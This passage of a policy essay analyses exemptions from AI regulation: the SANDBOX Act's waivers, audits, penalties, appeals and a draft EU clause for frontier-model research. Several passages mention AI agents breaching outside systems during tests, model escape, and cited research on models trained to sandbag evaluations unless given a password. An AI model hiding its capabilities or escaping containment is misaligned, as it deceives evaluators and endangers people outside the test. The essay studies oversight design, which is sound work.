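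Notification is less burdensome than approval in advance. The company tells the regulator which exemption it is using and why, then starts work without waiting. This doesn't stop anyone from using an exemption at first, but it gives auditors a list to sample from and makes a named manager responsible for the claim. Notification would be a reasonable minimum for most exemptions from safety duties. Approval in advance is worth the delay mainly where the harm would be severe or impossible to reverse.

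### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a system of advance approval in the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that obstruct an AI product. The bill was not law in February 2026, when AGORA collected its text (*SANDBOX Act*, 2025). It was still controversial in September, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published a report against it, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

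A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The company would list each regulation it wanted waived, explain why, describe the foreseeable risks and argue that the benefits outweighed them. The director would have 14 days to send the application to the agency that enforces the regulation, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. A company granted a waiver would then sign an agreement on how it would limit the risks.

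The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* argues that the bill would let developers experiment while remaining accountable. The committee points out that more than fifty countries have similar schemes, known as sandboxes, for financial services. According to Lawfare, the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax a rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are too hard to understand. A waiver might let a bank try a more accurate model, but it would also deprive rejected borrowers of the explanation they need to challenge a mistake.

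The bill's criteria are loose. The applicant has to describe at least one of five listed benefits, and one of these is greater efficiency for its own business. Almost any commercial product would qualify, so approval depends on how the agency weighs the risks. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which may exclude the loss from a wrongly refused loan.

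The director would also have too many roles. A company refused by an agency could appeal to the director, who could overrule the agency, a power that the consumer group Public Citizen opposes. The director could even file an application and, if an agency refused it, decide whether the refusal should stand. Any company could then apply to use the resulting waiver, which would make it almost a carve-out. If an agency missed its deadline, the director would presume that it had no objection and "may proceed with the application". Public Citizen says the application would then succeed automatically, which slightly overstates the text, but an understaffed agency could easily lose its chance to object.

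Goodwin warns in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that waivers could become political favours. The link between donations and exclusions from the China tariffs makes this a reasonable concern. His complaint about transparency is less convincing, at least when the waivers are compared with existing AI exemptions. The director would have to report to Congress each year how many applications were received and how many were granted, and name every company with a waiver. No such list exists for the EU's research exemption.

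The director would also recommend repealing regulations if companies had operated safely without them. Using exemptions to find bad rules is a good idea, but small trials can't rule out rare harms. If none of 10,000 customers suffered an injury, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000. With ten million customers, that would be 3,000 injuries.

Other bills have taken up the same idea. Congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* (2026) summarises Senator Mike Lee's proposal for waivers in all industries, which a different White House office would run. The CLARITY Act, which is mainly about digital assets, would create "AI Innovation Labs" for financial companies. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that 78 organisations asked the Senate to remove the labs from the bill, arguing that companies can develop AI while following existing law.

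### Who reviews and who pays

The reviewer should not belong to a body whose main job is to promote the AI industry. The applicant should not choose the reviewer either, because it could look for a lenient one, as some athletes and parents looked for willing doctors. The applicant could still pay for the review by giving the regulator a fixed fee, and the regulator could assign a reviewer who earns the same whether or not the exemption is granted.

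Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to carry out risk assessments. They also note that, according to the AI Act, certifiers still have limited experience. For the next few years, a regulator may do better to hire a small expert staff for the most dangerous cases and leave the rest to notification and audits.

### Duties that should survive

A drafter can decide which duties to waive by considering whom each one protects. The duty to give customers documentation can be waived until a model has customers. Duties on security, containment and incident reporting should stay in force, because they protect people who never agreed to take part in the research. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government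 websites, during tests.

The duty to report incidents should cover any case in which a model reaches a system outside the test. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" involves serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model entered another company's network and left without damaging anything, that might not count as one.

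The SANDBOX Act would require companies to report an incident within 72 hours of when it happened. A company that discovered a break-in on the fourth day would already be late, so counting from discovery would be fairer. But that would give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so they should also have to monitor their tests. The bill preserves consumers' existing rights to sue for damages, as any exemption for products on sale should.

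### Expiry, renewal and late claims

An exemption should last only as long as the facts behind it are likely to hold. For the most capable models, a year is probably long enough, since open-weight models often catch up with closed ones in well under a year. An exemption for a simple office tool could last much longer.

Waivers under the SANDBOX Act would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement without correcting the problem. This rule favours companies that already have waivers. In sport, an athlete renewing an exemption has to meet all the criteria again, which is stricter but means more paperwork. A drafter could compromise by allowing a short form for the first renewal and requiring a full application for the second.

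The bill would also make waivers hard to end early. The director could revoke one only if the company broke its agreement and did not fix the breach within 30 days. A company that followed its agreement could keep the waiver for the rest of its term even if the product proved much more dangerous than expected. A regulator should be able to end an exemption when the criteria for granting it are no longer met, and to suspend it immediately in an emergency.

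Late claims for an exemption are less reliable, so they should be valid only for real emergencies and only if made within a few days. A company that would have qualified but forgot to apply could pay a reduced fine, like the two-month ban for athletes with a genuine medical need.

A different problem arises when a company comes under the rule halfway through a project, perhaps because it has outgrown a size limit. Athletes who were taking a banned drug before WADA's rules applied to them need permission only for future use, which is a sensible approach.

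### A register and random audits

The regulator should publish a register that names each exempt company and gives the purpose of its exemption in one sentence, but keep technical files and security plans confidential. It should also publish its reasons for refusing exemptions, without naming the companies, so that later applicants know what to expect.

Random audits can then check whether the approved companies deserved their exemptions. If 5% of exemptions are improper, an auditor who examines 60 at random and recognises every improper one has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). If the auditor recognises only half of the improper exemptions examined, the chance falls to 78%, and it takes 119 audits to reach 95%.

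Auditing sixty exemptions can reveal a problem but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If the auditor found three improper exemptions among the sixty, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. To estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points, the auditor would need to examine about 290 of the 800 exemptions in the reviewed example. Frontier models would have too few exemptions to sample, so the regulator should inspect them all.

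### Penalties

Suppose a company can save €400,000 by falsely claiming an exemption and risks a fine of €15 million. A false claim is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 2.7% (400,000 ÷ 15,000,000). Auditing 60 of 800 exemptions gives each company a 7.5% chance of an audit, which would be enough if the auditor caught most of the false claims it audited.

Smaller companies face much lower maximum fines under the AI Act. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, the next size up.

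| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €10 million | €300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| Medium-sized | €50 million | €1.5 million | 27% |
| Small mid-cap | €150 million | €4.5 million | 9% |
| Large | €500 million | €15 million | 2.7% |
| Very large | €10 billion | €300 million | 0.13% |

The smallest company in the table would profit even if it were certain to be caught, as long as it did not have to comply afterwards. The 7.5% chance of an audit would not deter the small mid-cap either. Regulators often fine companies less than the maximum, which weakens deterrence for every company in the table.

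However, €400,000 is a high estimate of the savings for a small firm. Yew and colleagues also cite an estimate that the act adds up to 17% to development costs, which would be €170,000 for a €1 million project. With savings of that size, the company with €10 million in turnover would be deterred if its chance of being caught were above 57%. That is still far higher than random audits are likely to achieve.

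Removing the cap on fines could bankrupt a small company over an honest mistake. It would be better to make any company that falsely claims an exemption pay back what it saved, on top of any fine, and take its product off the market until it complies. For a company with only one product, the threat of having to withdraw it is probably more serious than the fine.

### Appeals

A company refused an exemption should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. Suppose that, in the reviewed example, all 200 refused companies appeal to a second panel that is as accurate as the first reviewer and makes its mistakes independently. The panel approves 38 of the 40 genuine applicants and 32 of the 160 others. Wrongful refusals fall from 40 to two, but the improper share of exemptions rises from 5% to 8%.

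If only applicants can appeal, appeals can only add exemptions. The SANDBOX Act has this flaw in its appeals to the director, although it allows courts to review agencies' decisions. A drafter could correct it by letting an independent official, such as a public advocate with access to the closed files, appeal doubtful approvals.

### A clause for research on frontier models

For frontier models, a stricter version of Article 2(8), the AI Act's exemption for work before release, could read:

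1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer may train, test and study it under this article instead of meeting the act's other duties for the model. A frontier model is one whose training will take more than 10²⁵ operations, including those used to generate training data, or one that the AI Office designates. Its developer may not rely on Article 2(6) instead.
2. At least 30 days before training begins, the developer must send the AI Office its research plan, planned computing, security measures and the name of a responsible manager.
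3. Before connecting the model to an outside network or testing its ability to attack computers, the developer must have its containment plan approved by a reviewer whom the AI Office selects. The reviewer must decide within 21 days. Silence counts as a refusal.
4. The developer must protect the model against theft, log who uses it and why, and monitor its tests. If the model reaches any system outside a test, the developer must report this within 72 hours of discovering it.
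5. The exemption ends if the developer uses the model for anything except testing or studying that model. It also ends on release, or after 12 months unless the AI Office renews it. A modified version counts as the same model.
6. The AI Office must publish the developer's name and the dates of the exemption. It may inspect the model and the logs without warning.
7. A late notice covers only later work. A developer may not release a frontier model in the EU until it has given the AI Office the complete logs.
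8. The AI Office may suspend the exemption immediately if the developer breaks a condition or the model poses an urgent danger. The developer may appeal to an independent panel, which must decide within 30 days.

Once the exemption ends, the full duties for systemic-risk models apply, even if the developer has not released the model. The table shows whether each known way of abusing exemptions would work under this clause.

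| Attempt | What stops it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Calling product development "research" | The label makes no difference, since commercial development is covered too | Little, because the developer gains nothing from the label |
| Using the model to build its successor | Paragraph 5 | Real work presented as a test |
| Running a risky test without telling anyone | Paragraphs 3 and 4 | An escape that the developer fails to notice |
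| Moving research data into a product | The logs, for a frontier model | Data used in a smaller product |
| Stopping just below the computing limit | The AI Office can designate the model | A model the AI Office has never heard of |
| Renaming the model to restart the 12 months | Modified versions count as the same model | A new model trained from scratch |
| Writing the paperwork after an accident | Late notices don't cover earlier work | Forged logs |
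| Training outside the EU | The developer can't release the model in the EU without the logs | Models that never reach the EU |
| Switching to another exemption | Paragraph 1 closes Article 2(6) | A claim of national security |

The clause is weakest against real work disguised as a test. A developer can reasonably ask some engineers to try a new model on their normal work to see how well it writes code. The AI Office would have to judge whether the scale of the trial fitted its stated aim, as the judges did with Japan's whaling. A trial with 50 engineers for two weeks could be a test, but one with 3,000 engineers for six months would be ordinary use.

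A developer could also hide what a model can do and tell the reviewer that the model needs little containment. Yew and colleagues cite research in which models were trained to do badly on a test unless the user entered a password. They compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions only during inspections. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching such training if they could retrain the model themselves, so the right to inspect has to include retraining as well as reading logs.

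### National security and open models

Reviewers of national security exemptions need security clearance, and the whole register may have to be closed. The regulator can still publish yearly totals, and a judge or an independent committee can replace the ordinary appeal panel. The exemption should waive public disclosure but not testing, because secrecy does not make a faulty system safer. An agency that lends its software to the police should have to notify a civilian regulator first.

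For open models, the review has to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The reviewer should consider what the model can do, including after someone removes its safeguards, and not how far it is behind the best closed model. Small models with no dangerous abilities could keep an automatic exemption from paperwork if they met the licence conditions.

### The costs

Getting an exemption under the SANDBOX Act could take 239 days, or almost eight months, if the application is refused and the company appeals. The application could spend 14 days with the director and 120 days with an agency, the appeal could take another 60 days, and the written agreement could take 45 more. This doesn't include the time the company needs to write its appeal. By then, a new AI product could be out of date. The clause on frontier models avoids some of this delay by letting ordinary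 training and testing start after a notice. But it could delay the tests of hacking ability that reveal how dangerous a model is, and a developer in a hurry might skip them.

Reviewers may also become too sympathetic to the companies they regulate. Few people outside the leading laboratories understand frontier models well, so many reviewers would have worked at those laboratories or hope to. Banning reviewers from working for an applicant for a year or two after the review would help, but it would make them harder to recruit. Political pressure could matter as much as personal ties. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills in September 2026, and a review body might find it hard to refuse companies that the government wanted to support.

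Fixed costs fall hardest on small laboratories. If an application cost €20,000 to prepare, it would add 2% to the cost of a €1 million project but only 0.02% to a €100 million one. Regulators can reduce the burden with short forms, free advice and no fees for small applicants. The clause on frontier models would rarely affect a small laboratory, because few can afford 10²⁵ operations. One that can should meet the same security and reporting duties as a large company, because a stolen or escaped model is just as dangerous whoever built it.
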